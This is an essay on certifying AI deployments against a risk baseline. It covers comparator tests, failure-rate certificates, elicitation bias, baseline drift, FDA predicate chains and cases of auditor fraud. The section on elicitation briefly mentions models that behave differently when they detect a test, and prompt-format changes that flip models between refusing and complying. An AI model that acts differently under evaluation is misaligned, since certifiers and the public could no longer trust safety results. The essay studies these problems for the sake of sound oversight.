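Many deployments replace human work whose mistakes nobody has counted. When a government office scores bids for a public contract, nobody can later prove that it chose the best one, because the losing bidders never do the work.

Lee and colleagues offer a *marginal-risk pattern* for such cases. Each of their patterns is a reusable outline for one part of a safety case, and sets out the problem, the kind of claim to make, the argument, the evidence and an example. For marginal risk, the claim is that the new system is no worse than a named comparator. The evidence comes from evaluating both systems with equivalent measures, and a non-inferiority test can supply the statistics. A reviewer should check that the comparator is fair, that both evaluations have the same scope, and that any differences are statistically significant. The last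 check suits a claim that the new system is better, so for a claim that it is no worse, the reviewer should look at the upper end of the confidence interval instead.

Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A certifier could measure how consistently the system scores tenders, but would need many cases. If two ways of scoring each gave inconsistent results 10% of the time, and each was tested on a separate set of 200 cases, the confidence interval for the difference between their rates would extend about 6 points in each direction. Consistent scores could also be incorrect, since two evaluators could agree on the wrong bidder every time.

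A pattern like this organises an argument but does not determine whether it is sound. To illustrate another kind of reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe a new language model that does at least as well as widely used models on safety tests, and is "therefore" acceptable. Equal test scores can support the marginal claim that the new model adds no risk above the existing ones, but calling it acceptable is an absolute claim about its risk.

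The question of what to measure is the subject of a framework by several of the same researchers, who work at Australia's national science agency. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person steps in. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing arrangement is tolerably safe, and compare the new one with it in up to three ways:

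- *Predictability* is how steady a system's outputs are. Evaluators repeat the same input, reword it or change its order, and measure how much the score moves. They also check whether the system becomes less certain as cases become more ambiguous.
- *Capability* covers test scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost.
- *Interaction dominance* comes from games between the two systems. In a persuasion duel, for example, each tries to change the other's position, and a system loses points for changing its own without good reason.

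The full procedure has 15 steps, from stating assumptions to publishing a record of the methods. One system *dominates* another if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If the measures conflict, the evaluator must call the systems incomparable and say what further tests might show which is better. This rule suits a certificate because it prevents a large gain in speed from hiding a loss of fairness. The published case study demonstrates only the first two of the procedure's four phases.

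The measures themselves are less convincing as evidence about risk. A reviewer who gives every application 3 out of 5 is perfectly predictable, but those scores don't distinguish good applications from bad ones. Chen and colleagues treat higher capability scores as better performance, but also assume that a more capable system has more potential to cause harm if left uncontrolled, so a higher score can count for or against a system. Winning a persuasion duel has little to do with scoring applications fairly. MARIA could support a claim that the AI gives steadier scores than the person it replaces, but not a claim that applicants face no more risk of an unfair decision, unless someone showed that steadier scores are also fairer.

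Disagreements between the two systems are more useful. Suppose a human reviewer and the AI each decide whether to accept or reject 1,000 new applications, and they agree on 960. In those cases, both are right or both are wrong, so the AI adds no errors. In each of the other 40, exactly one of them is right. The AI therefore adds at most 40 errors per 1,000, and the certifier can work this out without knowing the right answer to any application. If a panel of experts examines only those 40 and sides with the human in 25 and the AI in 15, the AI makes 10 more errors per 1,000 than the human. Chen and colleagues similarly advise saving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk disagreements. This method counts minor and disastrous errors equally, so the certifier would also have to look at what the errors were.

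### A certificate for a failure rate

Where the right answer is known, an evaluator can estimate a failure rate directly. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate in two stages, modelled on the approval of aircraft systems. First, a public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions that the certificate covers, ε. Then the developer tests whether the system meets that limit, using two statistical tools that need only the system's outputs. The first tool, RoMA, examines one input at a time:

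1. It takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, all within the range ε.
2. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in its favourite wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a random disturbance would make the system choose the wrong answer.

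The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds an allowance for sampling error.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They consider glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each condition *i* has a weight $\omega_i$ for how often the car encounters it, and the total must stay within the limit:

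$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

They take δ from the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real braking system.

Meeting that limit would be extremely difficult. gRoMA's allowance for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions and so requires large samples. To keep the allowance at or below *t* with 99% confidence, the developer needs

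$$n = \frac{\ln(100)}{2t^2}$$

images. The allowance alone must be no larger than δ, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, that is more than 70,000 years of testing. A limit of 1 in 100 would take about 23,000 images, which is practical.

The fitted curve is another weak point when failures are rare. A chance of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution, where an ordinary sample has no data to show whether the curve fits. In one check that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimate differed from the exact answer by 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy is excellent for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

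The procedure also begins only with images that the system classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the system misses in a clear, unaltered image would not count towards the failure rate. The aviation limit is a rate per hour, while RoMA estimates a rate per altered image. To compare the two, someone would have to work out how many images the brake depends on in an hour and how often mistakes on successive images occur together.

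Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate excludes deliberate attacks and any conditions outside ε. They also note that the normal distribution often doesn't fit when the disturbances are typing errors in a language model's input, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds. Provided the limit isn't too small, the method could support a claim about how often a defined range of random disturbances to a camera makes a correct answer wrong, but not a claim that criminals gain nothing from a chatbot.

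The division of labour is still worth copying. An authority that sets the limit in public has to defend it, and a developer can't adjust it after seeing the results. Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same δ and ε and may contradict the certificate, which is impossible with a general assurance that a system is safe.

The certificate concerns absolute risk, but a certifier could adapt it to added risk by testing the old system too. Let *U* be the upper limit on the new system's failure rate and *L* the lower limit on the old one's. If *U* − *L* is no more than the tolerance, the new system passes. When each limit holds with 99% confidence, both hold with at least 98% confidence.

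### Do shared errors cancel between two AI models?

In a flood study, errors common to both runs largely cancel because the engineer changes only the building. Replacing one AI model with another changes much more. The result depends on *elicitation*, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do, and the same effort may work better on one model than on the other.

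Suppose a new model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks when someone uses it well, and the old model can complete 40%. The true difference is 10 percentage points.

| How much of each model's ability the testers bring out | New model's score | Old model's score | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of both | 30% | 24% | +6 points |
| 60% of the new, 90% of the old | 30% | 36% | −6 points |

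In the first row, the testers underestimate both models to the same degree, but the error only partly cancels, and the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 6. In the second row, they have had a year to learn how to use the old model and only a week with the new one, so the new model appears safer even though it is more dangerous. After the release, users would learn to use the new model as well as the old one, and the certificate would then be wrong.

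Errors of this size are plausible. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. A certifier with a tolerance of 2 points could get either verdict by choosing the format. Human users add further variation. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

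Evaluators can give the new model and the older one identical prompts and tools, but the comparison may be skewed if they wrote the prompts for the older model. They can instead find the best set-up for each model separately, spending equal time and computing on each. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the evaluators' skill with each model. A careful evaluator would use both approaches and require the new model to pass under each.

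The comparison should keep some differences in equipment. If the company plans to sell its new model with a web browser and the old one has none, removing the browser to make the test fair would measure a product that nobody will use. The same applies to safeguards. A test with the classifiers off shows what could happen if they failed or someone got around them, while a test with them on is closer to what ordinary users will encounter. A certificate has to specify which of these it covers. If one model behaves differently when it detects a test, the error would affect only that model's results, and better prompts might not remove it.

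Evaluators can check whether they have stopped too early by recording the new model's score as they spend more time on elicitation. If the score rises from 20% after one day to 26% after three and 30% after a week, another week would probably raise it further. The 30% is only a lower limit on what the model can do, but certifying that the deployment adds no risk requires an upper limit.

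## Does the certificate stay true as systems change and deployments add up?

Even if an auditor could measure added risk precisely, the certificate would cover only one version of a system, compared with the world as it was on one date. Developers release new models every few months, and each release can change the baseline for the next.

### Twenty small steps

Suppose a regulator lets each release of a model be up to 5% riskier than the one before. If every release is the full 5% riskier, the risk after *n* releases is $1.05^n$ times the original.

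| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

All 20 releases pass, and the last is about 2.65 times as risky as the original. This is *baseline drift*, in which total risk rises because each deployment is compared with a baseline that earlier deployments have raised. If the regulator had kept the original as the baseline, the second release would have failed.

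The figure of 2.65 is a worst case. A release that passes a non-inferiority test will usually add less than 5% to the risk, and some releases will reduce it. But a company that saves money by loosening its safeguards has a reason to use the whole allowance every time. It can also split a large change that would fail the test into smaller ones that would pass. For example, ten updates that each raise the risk by 4.8% would together raise it by about 60%.

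Stating the tolerance as a fixed amount slows the growth in risk, because the increases no longer compound. But if the original risk is 100 deaths a year and each release is allowed to add 5, 20 releases could still double the risk.

A company that releases two models a year would need ten years to take 20 steps. Five companies that each release four models a year and compare them with the riskiest model on the market could take the same 20 steps in one year.

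Alaga and Chen distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

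A post-AI baseline can still help predict what would happen if one company held its model back, but 20 companies could each make that prediction honestly without anyone adding up the total risk.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer could shift everyone's baseline by releasing a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk could rise gradually across the industry without anyone detecting it.

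For AI, this argument rests mostly on reasoning about what could happen. Medical devices have a longer record.

### A hip implant and its ancestors

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market through section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions about safety.

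The system began with a nearly fixed baseline. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the 1976 law had manufacturers compare new devices with those already on the market when it passed. A 1990 law also permitted comparisons with devices that had entered the market since. A manufacturer could then compare a new device with one that had itself qualified by comparison with an earlier device.

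*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one of these chains. DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip joint with a metal ball that moved against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry spanned 95 devices and more than five decades.

RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash prostheses. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely than other hip patients to need the implant replaced.

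Patients with the ASR XL had the same problem. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of them needed such an operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

This case involved more than small increases compounding, and the 510(k) test has no numerical margin like the 5% in the example above. DePuy relied on three features that each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The oldest hips in the chain had also performed badly, so a baseline fixed at those hips would not have caught the problem. For a patient in 2008, the relevant comparison was with the conventional hip that a surgeon would otherwise have implanted.

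A chain of comparisons can also end at a product with a different purpose from the first. In an example from *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 1995 test for illicit drugs served as the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, which in turn served as the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour originated. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database.

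Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for the same pattern in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. They found 50 devices, going back to a 1981 system for freezing tissue, and the FDA had classified them under 15 product codes. More complex technology could enter the chain when a manufacturer combined features of several well-understood devices.

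AI medical devices now form chains, in which the FDA clears a new device by comparing it with an earlier AI device that was itself usually cleared this way. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 141 different primary predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, for the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Of these predicates, 91 were AI devices, and 137 had originally reached the market through 510(k).

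### The critics and the FDA's reply

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that 510(k) clearance shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. Many predicates had never had an individual safety review. The Institute recommended replacing the 510(k) route, but it did not believe unsafe devices had created a public-health crisis, and it thought long use in practice gave some confidence in older devices.

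Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the route "should not be eliminated", as MedCity News reported. Seven years later, he and the agency's commissioner acknowledged in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D* (Gottlieb and Shuren, 2018) that nearly 20% of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, but denied that this made the devices unsafe. They wanted manufacturers to use newer predicates or to meet performance criteria that the FDA would set and update, which they called a "contemporary baseline". The FDA had also moved metal-on-metal hips to its strictest form of review, so manufacturers could no longer get them cleared by comparison with a predicate. In a follow-up statement, they announced final guidance on using performance criteria for certain well-understood devices, and accepted that some established technologies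 would still need old predicates.

Contemporary and post-AI baselines both change over time. The regulator updates a contemporary baseline to make it stricter as technology improves, while a post-AI baseline depends on whichever dangerous model a developer has most recently released.

The evidence on recalls partly supports each side. In a study reported by RAPS (2023), about 11% of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 later had a moderate-risk or high-risk recall. Only 6.1% of the recalled devices had cited a predicate that had itself been recalled, so bad predicates can't explain most recalls. The connection looks stronger for Class I recalls, the most serious kind. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices with a Class I recall among their predicates had about 6.4 times the Class I recall risk of matched controls.

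A manufacturer can legally cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has ordered it off the market. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, a non-binding draft from 2023, favours predicates without a design-related recall.

Newer predicates may not help, though. According to MedTech Dive, researchers found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates. This may be because simple products with a settled design tend to have old predicates. If so, replacing an old predicate with a new one would not make a complicated device any safer.

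### Many buildings on one river

The flood rule also uses a moving baseline, since the engineer's model of the existing river includes what people have already lawfully built. The baseline drifts very little because the allowed rise is 0.00 feet. But a rise of 0.004 feet rounds down to 0.00, and 35 such rises at the same place would add up to 0.14 feet.

Indiana's limit of 0.14 feet is cumulative. If seven projects each raised the water by 0.02 feet at the same place, they would use up the whole allowance, and an eighth would fail even if it raised the water no more than the first.

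A cumulative limit only works if someone keeps records of what people have built. Under the no-rise rule, FEMA issues a violation to a community if it finds development in a floodway and the community has no certificate for it on file. Nobody in the area can then get a Letter of Map Amendment, which corrects the map for a property wrongly shown in a flood zone. If the community doesn't resolve the violation, FEMA may suspend it from the federal flood insurance programme. Neighbours therefore have a financial interest in whether the town checks each certificate.

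The Association of State Floodplain Managers promotes a broader approach called *no adverse impact*, which holds that one owner's project should not harm other people's property or rights. Harm can include erosion, faster water and larger flood peaks as well as a higher flood level. A community can also apply the principle in the flood fringe, which the no-rise rule does not cover.

The *Floodplain Development Guide* (2021) of Larimer County, Colorado, requires an engineer to sign both a no-rise certificate and a No Adverse Impact Certificate for development in a floodway. The second certificate may cover harms that occur even without a rise in water level, but it is harder to support because the engineer also has to determine, for example, whether the river will erode a neighbour's bank.

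### When the certified system changes

The developer of an AI system can update the model, give it new tools, sign up more users or remove a safeguard, sometimes all in the same month. Suppose a certifier approves a health chatbot that has a million users and causes 2 additional serious injuries a year, when the tolerance is 5.

| What changes | Added injuries a year | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
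| Nothing | 2 | Yes |
| A filter that stopped 95% of dangerous answers now stops 90% | 4 | Yes |
| The number of users grows to 3 million | 6 | No |
| Both | 12 | No |

Growth in users takes the deployment over the limit without any change to the software, so a certificate that names only the model's version would still look valid. The weaker filter alone stays within the limit, but the two changes together multiply injuries by six. A certifier therefore has to assess all changes since the last certificate together. The European railway method similarly counts earlier changes that the proposer judged insignificant.

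Old test results are harder to apply when a system gains new tools. A chatbot that gains the ability to order medicines, for example, can cause harm in ways the original test never covered. The certificate can also become false even if the developer changes nothing, for instance if attackers find a way around the safeguards or a competitor withdraws the model that served as the baseline.

When a project will raise the flood level, FEMA approves it provisionally before construction and officially afterward. Larimer County's engineer can ask for a certificate of a building's elevation at any stage, usually when the foundation is complete, at the end of construction, or both. An AI certifier could similarly give provisional approval to the version tested before release, then confirm that approval after checking the tools, safeguards and number of users in the actual service.

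That procedure would be slow for software that changes every month. For AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

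For example, a program might find 90% of the tumours in chest scans. Its plan could let the manufacturer retrain it every three months for new scanners, as long as it still found at least 89% on a fixed set of test scans. If the plan instead allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, the program could be finding only 86% of tumours after a year. Teaching it to find broken ribs would be outside the plan and need a new application.

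US law also prevents one kind of drift between products. If another manufacturer cites the program as a predicate, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made later under the plan.

This approach would suit a planned change to a chatbot's filter better than the release of a new general-purpose model, because developers often can't list such a model's capabilities in advance and so can't specify a test for each one.

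Proposals for AI re-certification are less detailed. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, since replaced, did set numerical triggers for reassessing a model. One was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted from the last model to receive a full assessment, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment. The triggers covered growth in capability but not in the number of users.

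State laws contain dates and events that a certificate could use. According to Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), New York's RAISE Act calls for confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports. These are reporting duties, but a certifier could also make the same events grounds for suspending a certificate.

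### What it costs to stop the drift

A fixed-date baseline stops drift most directly, but it can block a model that would change very little. Suppose a harm was expected to cause 100 deaths a year in 2023, and the limit is set at 110. Other developers' models have since raised the expected toll to 150. A new model that adds 1 death a year will fail, even though blocking it would leave the toll at 150 and the model may have large benefits.

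This is a good objection to blocking a single model whose small effect has been measured well. It is less persuasive as a reason to exempt all such models, because 50 models that each add 1 death would raise the toll from 150 to 200. A regulator could exempt very small additions from the fixed limit, much as the NRC considers small risk increases at a nuclear plant without calculating the total. The regulator would still need to limit the sum of the exempted additions.

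A fixed baseline can also be too lenient if the world becomes safer. If better defences had reduced the toll from 100 to 60, a model that raised it to 105 would pass while adding 45 deaths a year. The regulator can prevent this by using both baselines, as suggested earlier for the security model, and requiring

$$R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{today}} \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{with}} - R_{2023} \le B$$

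where *B* is the largest total rise that it will accept since 2023. Both conditions need a measured baseline, and the 2023 one will become harder to measure as time passes. Researchers would have to find people who can still work as people did before modern AI, and give them search engines that return no AI-written answers. They could reuse old results instead, but the old tests may not cover the dangers of new models.

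A shared risk budget works like Indiana's cumulative limit. The regulator sets a total for all developers, and each release uses up some of it. The developers then have to compete for it. Giving it to whoever applies first would encourage developers to rush, while equal shares would give a company with a thousand users as much as one with a hundred million. An auction would favour the richest companies. A developer could return its share by retiring a model, unless people had already downloaded the weights.

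Risks are also easier to add up for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If two chatbots with separate users each injure 10 people a year, together they injure 20. But two models that help the same criminals break into the same networks may do little more damage than one. Adding their separate risks would overstate the total, so the regulator might refuse a release that adds little risk.

An expiry date is simpler to administer, and it catches changes that nobody reported. However, if each renewal compares the system with the previously certified version, the risk can still rise by 5% at every renewal. Testing also takes time. If a certificate lasted three months and renewal needed an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with novices, the next trial would have to begin about five weeks after the certifier signed. If the results were late, the regulator would have to either suspend a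 service that millions of people might use or extend the certificate without evidence.

Monitoring can find harms that tests before release miss. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on 193 high-risk medical devices that went through the FDA's stricter review. Most characteristics the researchers could observe beforehand had no significant association with later recalls. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for collecting reports of harm from AI systems because many risks depend on context and may become apparent only after deployment.

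The hip registries were especially useful because they compared each implant with others in use at the same time. In Australia, the ASR's high failure rate was evident after nine months. A registry of AI incidents would need a similar comparison, with at least a rough count of each system's users, or the most popular chatbot would look like the most dangerous.

Monitoring is much better at detecting large increases than small ones. Suppose a service normally has 10 serious incidents a month. If the rate doubled, a statistical test would probably detect the change within a month or two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase, it would need records of about 3,200 incidents, or more than 26 years of data. Monitoring might therefore detect the combined effect of small increases from 20 releases without detecting the increase from any one of them.

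The regulator also has to be able to act on a warning. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although customers may by then depend on it. A surgeon can replace a faulty hip implant only by operating again. If the certified system is an open-weight model, the regulator can withdraw the certificate, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it.

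## Why have independent certifiers signed false statements?

A certificate can also be false when the certifier signs it. The best evidence of how often this happens and what reduces it comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's potentially heavy polluters to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that looked strict on paper. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons a year, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An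 auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose the right to practise.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and hardly reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants (233) for a reformed system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

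- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

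The other 240 plants kept the ordinary system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants from both groups. The figures below for the reformed system are approximate because they come from a regression that also adjusts for region.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
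| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| False "compliant" readings (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform eliminated about four-fifths of the false readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors also often reported readings just below the limit. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit. The auditors had apparently been inventing numbers that would attract little attention.

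About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

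The pollution estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

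The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Some of the data still help narrow down the explanation.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the reformed system. The results therefore don't depend on more honest firms having joined the reform. The extra income alone can't explain them either, because a firm had that income whichever plant it visited.

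The evidence about accuracy pay, which began only in the second year, is weaker. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Since every reformed plant got accuracy pay at the same time, something else could have caused the jump. Repeat visits may also have had their own effect. After the colleges re-checked one of a firm's clients, the firm's reports on plants in the ordinary system became more accurate, perhaps because the firm realised that those plants could be re-checked too.

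The experiment provides no comparable evidence about random assignment or the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor can take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checks them. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins clients, even with some re-checking. An auditor assigned at random still can't afford to take the measurements if the fee is too low. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

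A little arithmetic shows why the severe penalties in the old system achieved so little. Suppose an auditor cares only about money. If lying brings a gain *g*, and the auditor has a probability *p* of getting caught and then loses *L*, honesty pays when

$$pL > g$$

Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly would have added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. If a repeat visit always exposes a lie and the colleges re-check 20% of readings, a loss of 130,000 rupees is enough to deter lying about any one reading. If the chance of detection is 1%, the loss has to exceed 2.6 million rupees. A team auditing the maximum of 15 plants a year at the ordinary fee would take about seven years to bring in that much.

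### The Brumadinho dam

The Gujarat auditors routinely lied about ordinary pollution. In Brazil, a certifier signed a statement shortly before one of the worst mining disasters, and courts are still deciding whether it was false.

Iron ore mines store wet waste, called *tailings*, behind dams. According to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), a Brazilian mine must send the National Mining Agency a specialist's declaration twice a year that each dam is stable. It must stop using any dam that lacks one. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared a dam stable at a mine near the town of Brumadinho. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. The dam collapsed four months later, on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

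Engineers measure a dam's stability by its *factor of safety*, which is the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. According to press accounts, TÜV SÜD's 2018 review found a factor of 1.09 for *liquefaction*, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow. Engineers commonly look for at least 1.3. A dam with a factor of 1.3 would hold unless the tailings were 23% weaker than engineers believed, while one with a factor of 1.09 would fail if they were just over 8% weaker.

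Survivors and relatives of the dead are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich. They say the company used safety standards below those required by Brazilian law and international norms, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026). TÜV SÜD replies that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when TÜV SÜD's engineers signed them. The company also says, in a statement in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems.

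That inspection is weak evidence that the dam was safe. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*, a panel of experts appointed by Vale found that a steep slope and a high water level had contributed to the collapse, and that the dam had shown "no apparent signs of distress" before it. If the panel is right, an inspector could have examined a dam that was close to failing and found nothing wrong. The calculation of the dam's strength was therefore especially important.

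Much of the evidence about commercial pressure comes from emails that TÜV SÜD staff exchanged in May 2018. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais obtained one exchange. According to Último Segundo, it suggests that employees in Brazil and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. The claimants also cite messages in which employees worried about losing Vale's business if they refused to certify its dams.

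Vale may have misled its certifiers as well as pressured them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) accused the company of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. It also alleged that Vale concealed important information from auditors and removed auditors who threatened its ability to get stability declarations. Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). The case ended in March 2023 with $55.9 million in penalties and repayments, according to NYU SEED, a database of securities cases. It concerned what Vale had told investors, so it did not establish what TÜV SÜD's engineers knew.

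Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has settled that question. Brazilian prosecutors charged 11 current or former Vale employees and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, according to CIM Magazine's *An unhappy anniversary*. A court banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in Brazil. In Germany, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are seeking more than €600 million. Munich prosecutors had still not charged anyone by December 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from the human rights group ECCHR.

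The civil court began hearing three of TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects no ruling before 2027. The claimants' lawyer says Brazilian staff had doubts and gave a presentation to a German engineer, after which the company decided to certify the dam. dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports that one of the Brazilian engineers testified that he had not discussed technical questions with the German engineer. The testimony matters because the parent company says it took no part in issuing the declarations.

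### The Boeing 737 MAX

TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable in absolute terms, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX based partly on a comparison with earlier aircraft. In March 2017, the FAA approved the first MAX by amending the existing 737's certificate. The MAX was the 12th aircraft derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

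When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the regulator can concentrate on the changes. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on someone identifying the changes and correctly judging how much each one matters. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which altered how it handled in some conditions. To make it handle more like the older 737, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

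The comparison with the older 737 could show that the two aircraft handled alike while MCAS was working properly, but not what would happen when MCAS malfunctioned, because the older aircraft didn't have it. The energy-loss coefficient in the flood example caused a similar problem, because it had no effect on the existing river but a large effect on the river with a building in it.

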